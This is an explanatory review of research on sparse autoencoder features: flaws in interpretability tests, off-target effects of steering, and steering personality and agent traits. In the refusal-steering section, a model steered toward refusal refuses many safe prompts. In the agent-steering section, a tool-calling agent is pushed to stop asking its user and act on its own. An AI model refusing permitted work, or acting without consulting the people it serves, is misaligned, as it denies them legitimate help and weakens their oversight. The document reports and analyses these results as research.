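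The frozen baselines show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a feature's decoder direction matches a concept, since features with largely random directions can also score high. This doesn't mean that trained features are random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines alongside it.

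### Finding concepts by chance

A large dictionary also makes false discoveries likely. Suppose we have 20 texts, half about medicine and half not, and 73,728 meaningless features that each fire on a text with probability one half. By chance, about 95 of those features would correctly separate medical from non-medical texts in at least 17 of the 20 cases, and someone who looked only at these texts might conclude that all 95 represent medicine.

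Sparse probing removes such flukes by testing the chosen features on new text. This test can't remove a random direction that really is slightly aligned with a concept. With enough random directions, some will be more closely aligned than others, and Korznikov and colleagues think this is one reason their baselines do so well in probing.

Structure in the text can also produce features that reveal little about the model. Heap and colleagues (cited by Korznikov and colleagues) found apparently meaningful SAE features in transformers with random weights. Those transformers had learned nothing, but their inputs were ordinary language, in which words and phrases recur. Training an SAE on a randomised copy of a model, as Bricken and colleagues did, helps identify features that come from the text alone.

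### Are the most active features less clean?

Most studies average their scores over a random sample of features and count each one equally. But a few features usually account for much of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of a feature on a token as its share of the total:

dominance of feature i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activity on a token. If three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the median SAE studied, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activity on each token, even though the dictionaries had thousands of features.

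Zhang and Wang's scoring method, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), samples features separately from each quarter of the dictionary, ranked by average dominance. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes a description from examples with high values.
2. The researchers sort other inputs into low, medium and high groups according to the feature's own range of values.
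3. A judge gets the description and one example from each group, without the values, and puts the three in order.
4. The score is the share of questions on which the whole order is right. Guessing would give one in six, or 17 per cent.

This design guarantees that every question contains examples from different parts of the feature's range. To test it, Zhang and Wang wrote correct descriptions for 80 synthetic features, and wrong ones that swapped the medium and high cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts values on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

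They then scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8 per cent and the other three quarters averaged 64.1 per cent. A gap of 2.3 points means about two more mistakes in every 100 questions. It is statistically very clear because there are so many SAEs, but about a third of the SAEs showed no such deficit. The size of the gap also depended on the design:

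| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |

JumpReLU and gated SAEs showed no significant deficit, and their dominant features scored slightly higher. (Gated SAEs determine separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.) Zhang and Wang suspect this is because the default training settings did not make these SAEs very sparse, leaving them with a high L0. On synthetic data with controlled sparsity, JumpReLU had the largest deficit.

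The average gap persisted across several checks, including longer descriptions, different explainers and judges, and comparisons between features that fired equally often. A test on 210 synthetic SAEs, with no language model as a judge, also found that dominant features were less likely to fire within a single concept. The effect is therefore probably real, but too small to support a general claim that the most active features are polysemantic and the rest are not.

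A feature with a low DAME score could still stand for one concept, because its strength may vary for reasons that a short description leaves out. Zhang and Wang also describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures activity inside the SAE, not how much the model's output depends on a feature.

### Feature sharding

Dominant features are also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

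Some of these pairs write similar directions but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, an SAE might have two features for colour, each firing in a different kind of sentence. Each would look narrow and well defined, but we couldn't use either one alone to tell when the model is representing colour.

The paper's real example comes from a TopK SAE with 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In the sample examined, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The cosine similarity was 0.21 between their encoder directions and 0.74 between their decoder directions.

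Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The first direction raised the logit of one chosen next token, "aim", by 0.56 on average, and the second raised it by 0.61. The two directions' effects on the output were very similar overall. Pairs of features with dissimilar decoder directions had less similar effects.

This is good evidence that the two features affect the model's output in similar ways, but it is less clear that the SAE has made a mistake. "The" and "whose" are both determiners, words that introduce a noun, so the model may represent something they share as well as something specific to each. Absorption would then produce the same pattern. For example, if "short" and "small" each had a feature that also wrote the "starts with S" direction, the two features would fire on different words, but their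 decoder directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

Zhang and Wang treat the two faults as distinct but accept that they can occur together. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fired in mostly different places. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly where the other did.

### Testing the tests

Mencattini and colleagues used their theory of the trade-off between sparsity, error and polysemanticity to check which of nine SAEBench scores can be trusted. They looked for pairs of SAEs in which one was at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. They argue that, under their theory, the better SAE should be more polysemantic, so a valid score should rate it as less clean.

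Automated interpretation was wrong on 89 per cent of such pairs for TopK SAEs trained on Gemma, and on 99 per cent for ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing was wrong on 35 per cent of the TopK pairs and 71 per cent of the ReLU pairs. A score unrelated to polysemanticity would be wrong about half the time. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that automated interpretation may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

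The audit's premise is doubtful, though. The theorem concerns the cleanest possible SAE under each limit on L0 and error, but the audit compares individual SAEs, which may be far from the cleanest. Even a perfect measure could therefore fail the audit. Suppose, for example, that two concepts at right angles never occur together, and each is present 20 per cent of the time.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error | True polysemanticity |
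|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one for each concept | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature, halfway between the concepts | 0.4 | 0.2 | ½ |

The first SAE has the same L0 as the second, less error and cleaner features. The audit would still predict that the first is more polysemantic, and would mark the true values as inverted.

Differences in dictionary size could produce many such pairs. Among SAEs of the same design and size, a lower L0 normally comes with a higher error, so one SAE rarely beats another on both. An SAE with a larger dictionary can do so much more easily, and the public SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma range from 4,000 to 65,000 features. Tian and colleagues note that wider SAEs tend to have better reconstruction and higher interpretation scores. If most of the pairs differ in size, the 89 per cent figure may mainly reflect that tendency. Repeating the audit separately for each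 dictionary size would help test this.

Chanin checked scores more directly, against known concepts. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. Sparse probing did reasonably well when the probe used one feature to detect one concept. Its scores then had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the dictionaries matched the true directions. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although the dictionaries differed widely in quality.

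The other two tests delete features linked to one concept and measure the effects on classifiers. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true directions. Spurious correlation removal gave a dictionary made of the exact true directions and values a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On real activations, both scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

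Even the better tests often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

He could not check automated interpretation this way, because synthetic vectors come with no text for a language model to describe. Mencattini and colleagues suggest building better measures from data whose meaning researchers control. Researchers could then compare a feature's description with concepts known in advance.

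## What else changes when one feature is turned up?

Steering a model means changing its behaviour by setting the value of a feature or adding a direction to its activations. Turning up one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often has off-target effects, which are changes in something other than the intended concept. Some of these occur because the feature is mixed, meaning that it stands for more than one concept. Others come from the way the model packs concepts together and from what its later layers do with them.

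### Two ways to steer with an SAE

Researchers can fix a feature at a chosen value, which they call clamping. They encode the activation vector x, replace the feature's value f with the chosen value α, and decode. If they also add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, the result is

x′ = x + (α − f)d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. Alternatively, they can skip the encoder and add a fixed amount of the direction:

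x′ = x + αd

Clamping a feature to α and adding α to it have the same effect wherever the feature is inactive. With α = 10, clamping adds 10 where the activation f is 0 and 6 where f is 4, but subtracts 2 where f is 12. A single clamp can therefore turn a feature up on one token and down on another, while adding always changes it in the same direction.

Leaving out the reconstruction error has a separate side effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a procedure that replaces the original vector with the edited reconstruction, so the model also loses whatever the SAE did not reconstruct.

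### Three sources of off-target effects

If we add 10 times a feature's unit-length direction to an activation vector, the reading of any concept changes by 10 times the cosine between the feature's direction and the concept's.

The feature may mix concepts, so turning it up can also move an unintended concept. If its direction is an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles, (v₁ + v₂)/√2, its cosine with each is 0.71, and pushing it by 10 moves both by about 7.1. The unintended change is smaller when the mixture is less even. In the earlier hedging example, the feature contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1, so pushing it by 10 would move concept 1 by 9.7 and concept 2 by 2.4.

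Because of superposition, directions can also overlap when each one stands for a single concept. If the directions for concepts 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.2, a push of 10 along the first raises the reading of concept 2 by 2. The effect of this change depends on the later layers. If the reading starts at 0, a neuron that fires only above 3 stays off, but doubling the push raises the reading to 4 and the neuron fires. Off-target effects can therefore appear suddenly as the push gets stronger. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), interference depends both on the angles between features and on which features are in use at the same time.

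A better dictionary could remove the mixing but not the overlap, which is a property of the model. We can compensate for overlap if we know both directions. In the example, adding 10.4 of concept 1's direction and subtracting 2.1 of concept 2's changes the readings by 10 and 0. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of correction to directions for human values, which had cosines of 0.7 to 0.85 with one another. Larger cosines require larger corrections. With a cosine of 0.8, we would have to add 27.8 of one direction and subtract 22.2 of the other, and the combined push would be 1.7 times as long as the original. The correction also protects only the concepts we include in it.

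Finally, later layers can link concepts whose directions are at right angles. If a later layer writes half a unit of "San Francisco" for every unit of "Golden Gate Bridge", adding 10 units of the bridge also adds 5 units of the city. Choosing a purer direction for the bridge doesn't prevent this, because the model has learned to associate the two. Depending on the purpose, we might count the city as part of the intended effect.

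### Why firing and effect can differ

A description based on the text that activates a feature shows only when the feature fires. The feature's effects depend on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it.

Arad and colleagues compared what activates a feature with how the feature affects the model's output. For each feature, they applied the logit lens to the decoder direction to list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. They calculated its output score by turning the feature up sharply after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much the probability of the top-ranked token on the list rose, adjusted for its rank.

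A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Turning it up slightly did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to the right strength made the model write a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

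The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and even those could steer the model badly. For example, turning up one that promotes the word "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

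A label can also fit the text that activates a feature and fail to predict what steering does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then pushed the model along the feature's direction by different amounts while it answered questions such as "Are you sentient?":

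| Push | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation, but 84 of 96 answers kept repeating phrases, compared with 7 of 96 without steering.

Gemma 2 2B provided a cleaner example. Turning down a similar feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent, as its label would predict. But the share in which the model called itself "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, which nothing in the label suggests. The text stayed as varied as before. Such switches may be uncommon, since the researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind.

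A feature may have a clear effect in one context and a different effect in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed the same active feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how every logit changed. If a feature worked like a simple control, these changes would point in about the same direction.

The researchers tested features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Across three SAEs, 10,632 of these features had enough usable contexts, and only 25 of them had one consistent direction of effect. For another 19 per cent, the effects showed some structure in a small number of directions. They also tested features that were active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of 239 such cases, three had a consistent direction. We would expect consistent directions to be rare for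 copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

This test is strict because a feature that reliably lowers "France" could still fail it if its small effects on thousands of other words vary. Removing a feature at its natural strength may also have less consistent effects than a large push, which can dominate everything else. Hoang and colleagues point out that varied effects don't show that a feature is polysemantic. The decoder direction stays the same in every context, but later layers respond to it differently.

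### Early steering experiments

In an encouraging early demonstration, researchers at Anthropic turned up a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could reduce social biases. A short summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, reports that the study tested 29 features and sometimes found off-target effects. One feature, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the study also found that the model's abilities declined outside a limited range of steering strengths, and that some features' effects did not match the text that activated them.

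The costs were larger in an experiment on refusal by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to give, and noted which SAE features were active in the refusal. They then clamped candidate features one at a time on 250 test prompts and kept the one that increased refusals most reliably. They compared clamping this feature at two values with simply adding a safety instruction to the prompt:

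| | No steering | Safety instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Unsurprisingly, turning up a refusal feature also makes a model refuse safe prompts. The drop in knowledge and mathematics scores is harder to explain, because the researchers found no refusals among those answers. On the multiple-choice knowledge test, the steered model became much more likely to answer "C".

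O'Brien and colleagues also turned up a feature for Western philosophy to see whether refusal was a special case. The model's scores could fall even further than with refusal, and it produced the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering did similar damage in Llama 3.1 8B, where the mathematics score fell from 79 to 61 per cent, so the problem isn't limited to one feature or one model. But the main comparisons did not include random directions of the same strength, so they can't show how much of the damage came from what the features represent.

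### AxBench

A few selected features can't show how well SAE steering works in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts and their matching features came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with automatically written labels. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, with a zero on any of them making the whole score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5.

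Averaged over the four layers, SAE features scored 0.17, while prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on examples, scored 0.62. Even difference in means scored higher than SAEs, at 0.24. It just subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

The researchers also used labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the feature that best distinguished text with the concept from text without it. This raised the average AUC for detecting concepts from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

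AxBench doesn't measure side effects on other concepts. A feature can get a low score because it disrupts the answer or because it fails to introduce the concept. A poor label can also cause a low score, because the benchmark then tests the feature on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels account for at least part of the SAEs' poor result.

### Choosing better features

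Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B but kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The first four rows and the original SAE result below come from Wu and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
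| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated test with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |

After filtering, SAE features scored close to LoRA in layer 20 and above ReFT-r1 in layer 31. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the scores from the original test. Their own unfiltered features already scored higher than the original ones, perhaps because the researchers drew different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Filtering raised those unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. It also drops every concept whose feature fails the filter, while the other methods were scored on all the concepts.

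In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead replaced the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, kept the 50 best matches from each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the Neuronpedia labels, so simpler concepts may explain part of the gain.

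The two studies disagree about which features steer well. Arad and colleagues conclude that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered by output score, but found that features chosen only by when they fired still steered surprisingly well. The results may differ because the studies measured firing differently. The input score compares single tokens, so it favours features that detect a particular word, such as "primary". Firing throughout a post about baseball is better evidence that a feature tracks a topic.

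Steering with several features may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not best, and that related features from a split concept can steer about as well. This fits with feature sharding, where features that fire in different contexts write similar directions.

Together, these results are good evidence that AxBench understated what SAE features can do. But they apply only to selected features, and someone who needs to control a particular concept may find that none of those features represents it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

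### Predicting side effects

It would help to know which features will cause trouble before using them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. His starting point was an approximation for small pushes. If g is the gradient of some later feature, meaning the direction in which a small push raises it fastest, then pushing by α along d changes that feature by about

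α(g · d)

A direction that overlaps with many such gradients will disturb many later features.

Duan steered by 1 along each feature's direction in a range of contexts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the change in the logits in each context and the mean change over all contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the logits. Duan then tried to predict both without steering, from measurements such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours, how often the feature fires with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits if sent straight to the output.

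In GPT-2 small, crowding among decoder directions was the best single predictor of how many later features were disturbed. Its rank correlation with that number was 0.47, or about a fifth of the variation in rank. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was the direct effect on the logits. Prediction was weakest in Gemma 2 2B. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses similar measures of crowding and joint firing to predict which features will steer well.

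To test the predictions, Duan ranked features that he had not used to fit the model, then steered the ones predicted to be cleanest and messiest on new text:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

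Screening improved both measures in GPT-2, though the evidence on collateral was weaker. Only the gain in stability was statistically reliable in Pythia, and only the reduction in collateral was reliable in Gemma and Llama. Screening reduced collateral in Llama by about a quarter, which is large enough to be useful, but the benefit changed when Duan switched to a dictionary four times as large.

The effects of even the cleaner features in Gemma and Llama varied widely between contexts, much as Hoang and colleagues found. Some of this variation could be noise, because a push of 1 is very small in Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation vector length of 772 at a later layer of the instruction-tuned version.

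Collateral also counts every change in a later feature as a side effect. If turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates "San Francisco", the score rises, even if the user wanted that effect. A feature may therefore score low either because its direction is clean or because it has few connections in the model.

### Measuring and reducing side effects

Researchers can easily miss side effects when they report only one overall score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to suppress social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. It suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that an aggregate score hid. Goyal and Daumé propose checking three things separately: general abilities and fluency, behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those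 related behaviours are preserved on unfamiliar inputs.

Tests for side effects on specific concepts have sometimes found very few. *SAE++* (2026) steered a model that writes image captions, and a judge checked whether this added or removed any of 20 unrelated concepts. The judge found a change in about 0.4 per cent of judgements when steering inserted a concept and 0.3 per cent when it suppressed one, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 per cent for random directions. But the 20 concepts rarely appeared in the captions before steering, so the test had little chance of detecting a removal. Related concepts would also be a harder test.

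SAE features may have an advantage over directions made by averaging activations. In experiments on diffusion language models, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) selected 20 features for each attribute, such as a topic or a tone. On average, the sets for two attributes shared only 1.1 features, while the averaged directions overlapped considerably more. *AlignSAE* (2025) goes further by using labels during training to tie each concept to its own feature. In a small test with 70 generated texts, steering these features introduced the intended concept without making the text less fluent.

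Another option is to steer only when a classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, since turning up a refusal feature does nothing useful on a harmless mathematics question. This avoids many side effects, although it doesn't make the feature itself any cleaner.

### How much of the damage comes from polysemanticity?

None of these experiments separates all the causes, but some offer partial evidence. Part of the damage comes from the size of the push, and would occur even if the direction represented only one feature. Suppose we take an activation vector and add a second vector at right angles to it that is 1.2 times as long. The result is √(1 + 1.2²), or about 1.56, times as long as the original. The next layer's normalisation divides by that length, so everything that was already in the vector reaches the layer at 64 per cent of its usual strength.

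Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the control that the refusal study lacked. They pushed Qwen backwards along a philosophy feature and, in separate runs, along 50 random directions, distorting the activation vector by the same amount each time. The variety of the model's vocabulary fell to 65 per cent of normal in both cases, so on this measure the feature did no more damage than a random direction.

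The kind of damage still depends on the direction. Turning down three features together, each related to philosophy, disclaimers or wonder, produced recipes that were templates filled with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of similar strength. This never happened in 360 texts with other sets of three features, though some of those sets made the text break down more often. On Gemma, turning up three features together ruined 58 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, compared with 2 per cent for random directions of the same size.

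The three Gemma directions were almost exactly at right angles, so overlap among them can't explain this. The researchers suggest that a model can compensate for losing one of these features but not all three. If so, the damage comes from how later layers use the features together. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that each feature also represents something else.

For every method in AxBench, including directions trained on labelled examples, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions. Together with the results for the philosophy feature in Phi-3 and the random directions in Qwen, this suggests that most of the broad loss of ability comes from how strong the steering is and how later layers respond to it. Cleaner features would probably do little to prevent this loss, unless they allow weaker steering to achieve the same result.

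Polysemanticity is a more likely cause of narrow side effects, where turning up one concept also brings in another. The arithmetic shows that these side effects can be as large as the intended effect, and mixed features are common in SAEs trained on synthetic data. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption, were better at removing one concept without disturbing others. That would be direct evidence that cleaner features have fewer side effects, but the result relies on the kind of deletion test that Chanin later found unreliable.

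The size of this contribution in real models is unknown. Overlap and learned links can also bring in a second concept, and their effects are hard to separate from those of mixing without a list of the model's true concepts. Researchers could compare these effects directly by training a small network on synthetic data with known concepts, then pushing it equally hard along an SAE feature, along the true direction of the matching concept, and along a random direction. Any extra side effects from the SAE feature compared with the true direction would measure the effect of mixing, and any extra from the true direction compared with the random one would measure the effect of overlap and learned links.

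## Can one character trait be steered without moving others?

Steering a language model along one character trait usually moves other traits too. Across studies, this side effect ranges from about a tenth of the intended change to more than the intended change itself. Part of the variation comes from how researchers build the steering direction, and part from how they score the traits.

### How a trait vector is built

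In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an automated way to turn a description of a trait into a steering direction. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to personality traits as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of a trait, such as "outgoing". It writes five pairs of contrasting instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, plus 40 questions on which the trait might show and a guide for scoring it from 0 to 100.
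2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction, while the researchers record its residual stream.
3. The researchers average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the "suppress" average from the "bring out" average. The difference is the persona vector.
4. They test the vector on the other questions and keep the layer where it works best.

Nothing in the subtraction isolates the trait. The vector contains every concept that is more common, or stronger, in one set of answers than in the other. If concept i has direction wᵢ and an average strength of aᵢ in the first set and bᵢ in the second, the vector is

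v = (a₁ − b₁)w₁ + (a₂ − b₂)w₂ + …

Suppose warm answers comfort the user 80 per cent of the time and agree with the user 70 per cent of the time, while cold answers comfort 10 per cent of the time and agree 40 per cent of the time. Subtracting the cold average from the warm average gives a "warmth" vector made of 0.7 times the comforting direction plus 0.3 times the agreeing direction, even if the model stores the two concepts at right angles. Feature hedging in a narrow SAE mixes concepts by the same arithmetic.

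Broad traits are harder to steer without moving others. Many studies use the Big Five, a standard model of human personality that consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait combines varied questionnaire items, so a vector for it represents what *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) calls "an average personality". That study's vectors were useful for detecting traits, but their steering effects depended strongly on context. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that even for narrower traits, such as rudeness, the best local direction varies across activation space. A single vector averages over those differences too.

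### Five traits of an agent

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B, an open model run as a tool-calling agent. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to try new approaches under uncertainty) and deference.

Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, each with one version meant to bring out a trait and one meant to suppress it, and passed the model's activations through nine SAEs trained at different layers. For each trait, he chose the SAE whose features best separated the two versions and trained a linear probe to tell them apart from the feature values. The steering vector is

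v = Dw

where w holds the probe's weight for each feature and D is the SAE's decoder. The vector is therefore a weighted sum of feature directions. For autonomy, 48 of the 16,384 features accounted for half of its squared length.

The agent then worked on 50 tasks, with tools for running code, searching the web, reading and writing files, and asking the user a question. Yap ran every task without steering and under 35 combinations of vector, strength and timing, or 1,800 runs in all. Without steering, 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and in 38 per cent of runs it called no tools. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions from an average of 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At strength 5, the agent stopped calling tools altogether. Steering had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing,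 so whether the model asks or acts seems to be determined while it reads the prompt.

Yap scored each trait from the record of tool calls:

- Autonomy is 1 if the run contains no question to the user, and 0 otherwise.
- Deference is 1 if the run contains at least one question, and 0 otherwise.
- Tool use is the number of tool calls other than questions.
- Persistence is the number of turns the agent took.
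- Risk is the share of tool calls that run code or write files.

The table shows each vector's effect on each measure at strength 2. Effects are given as Cohen's d, which is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects with p below 0.05.

| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
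| Autonomy | 0.94* | 0.68* | 1.29* | 1.29* | 0.52* |
| Tool use | 1.00* | 0.62* | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75* |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52* | −0.49* | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94* | 0.45* | 0.47* | 0.40* | 0.65* |
| Deference | −0.94* | −0.68* | −1.29* | −1.29* | −0.52* |

Every vector raised autonomy and lowered deference. The persistence and risk vectors moved autonomy by 1.29, far more than they moved their own targets (0.52 and 0.40). The persistence vector shortened runs and the deference vector made the agent less deferential, the opposite of their intended effects. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one "agency axis", from asking to acting, and that the traits differ mostly in the kind of action the model takes. For example, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code with the autonomy vector at strength 2, while 88 per cent were web searches with the tool-use vector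 at strength 3.

The autonomy and deference rows are the same measurement with opposite signs, because both depend only on whether the agent asked the user anything. Yap acknowledges this and points out that the tool-use and risk measures also rose. This reasonably supports an agency axis for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which all clearly increased the number of other tool calls.

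The evidence is much weaker for the persistence and risk vectors. A run with no tool calls counts as autonomous because it contains no question, even though an agent that neither asks nor acts is not more autonomous in any useful sense. A rise from 54 to 100 per cent in the share of runs without a question would give a d of 1.29, and a starting share of 54 per cent also fits the other three autonomy scores. These two vectors therefore probably stopped the agent from asking questions without reliably increasing its other tool calls.

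Strong steering may also disrupt the agent's behavior in general. This model asks the user by default, so any disturbance large enough to stop it from asking would raise its autonomy score. That could explain why a vector for deference reduced deference. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test this, but Yap reports no such runs.

### Accurate probes that steer differently

Yap's risk and tool-use vectors come from the same SAE at the same layer and are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.065. Their probes were almost equally accurate, with an R² of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use, but the tool-use vector made the agent call more tools, while the risk vector mainly stopped it from asking questions.

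The risk direction changed behaviour too much to be called causally inert, as Yap does, but a probe's accuracy still doesn't show what its direction will do. A probe can use anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including wording that doesn't affect how later layers determine the action. Arad and colleagues similarly found that an SAE feature's effect on output can fail to match the text that activates it.

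Steering vectors at nearly right angles to each other can still affect the same behaviour. The largest cosine between any two of Yap's five vectors was 0.086, though most of them belong to different layers and are hard to compare. All five made the model ask the user fewer questions. Later layers can turn different changes in the activations into the same change in behaviour.

### Do personality traits move together?

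Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how scores on the Big Five traits moved under steering in 13 models. They built each vector by subtracting averages, using 500 short first-person statements expressing a trait and 500 expressing its opposite. They then raised the steering strength in equal steps from zero to the best value they had found, scoring the model's answers on all five traits at each step.

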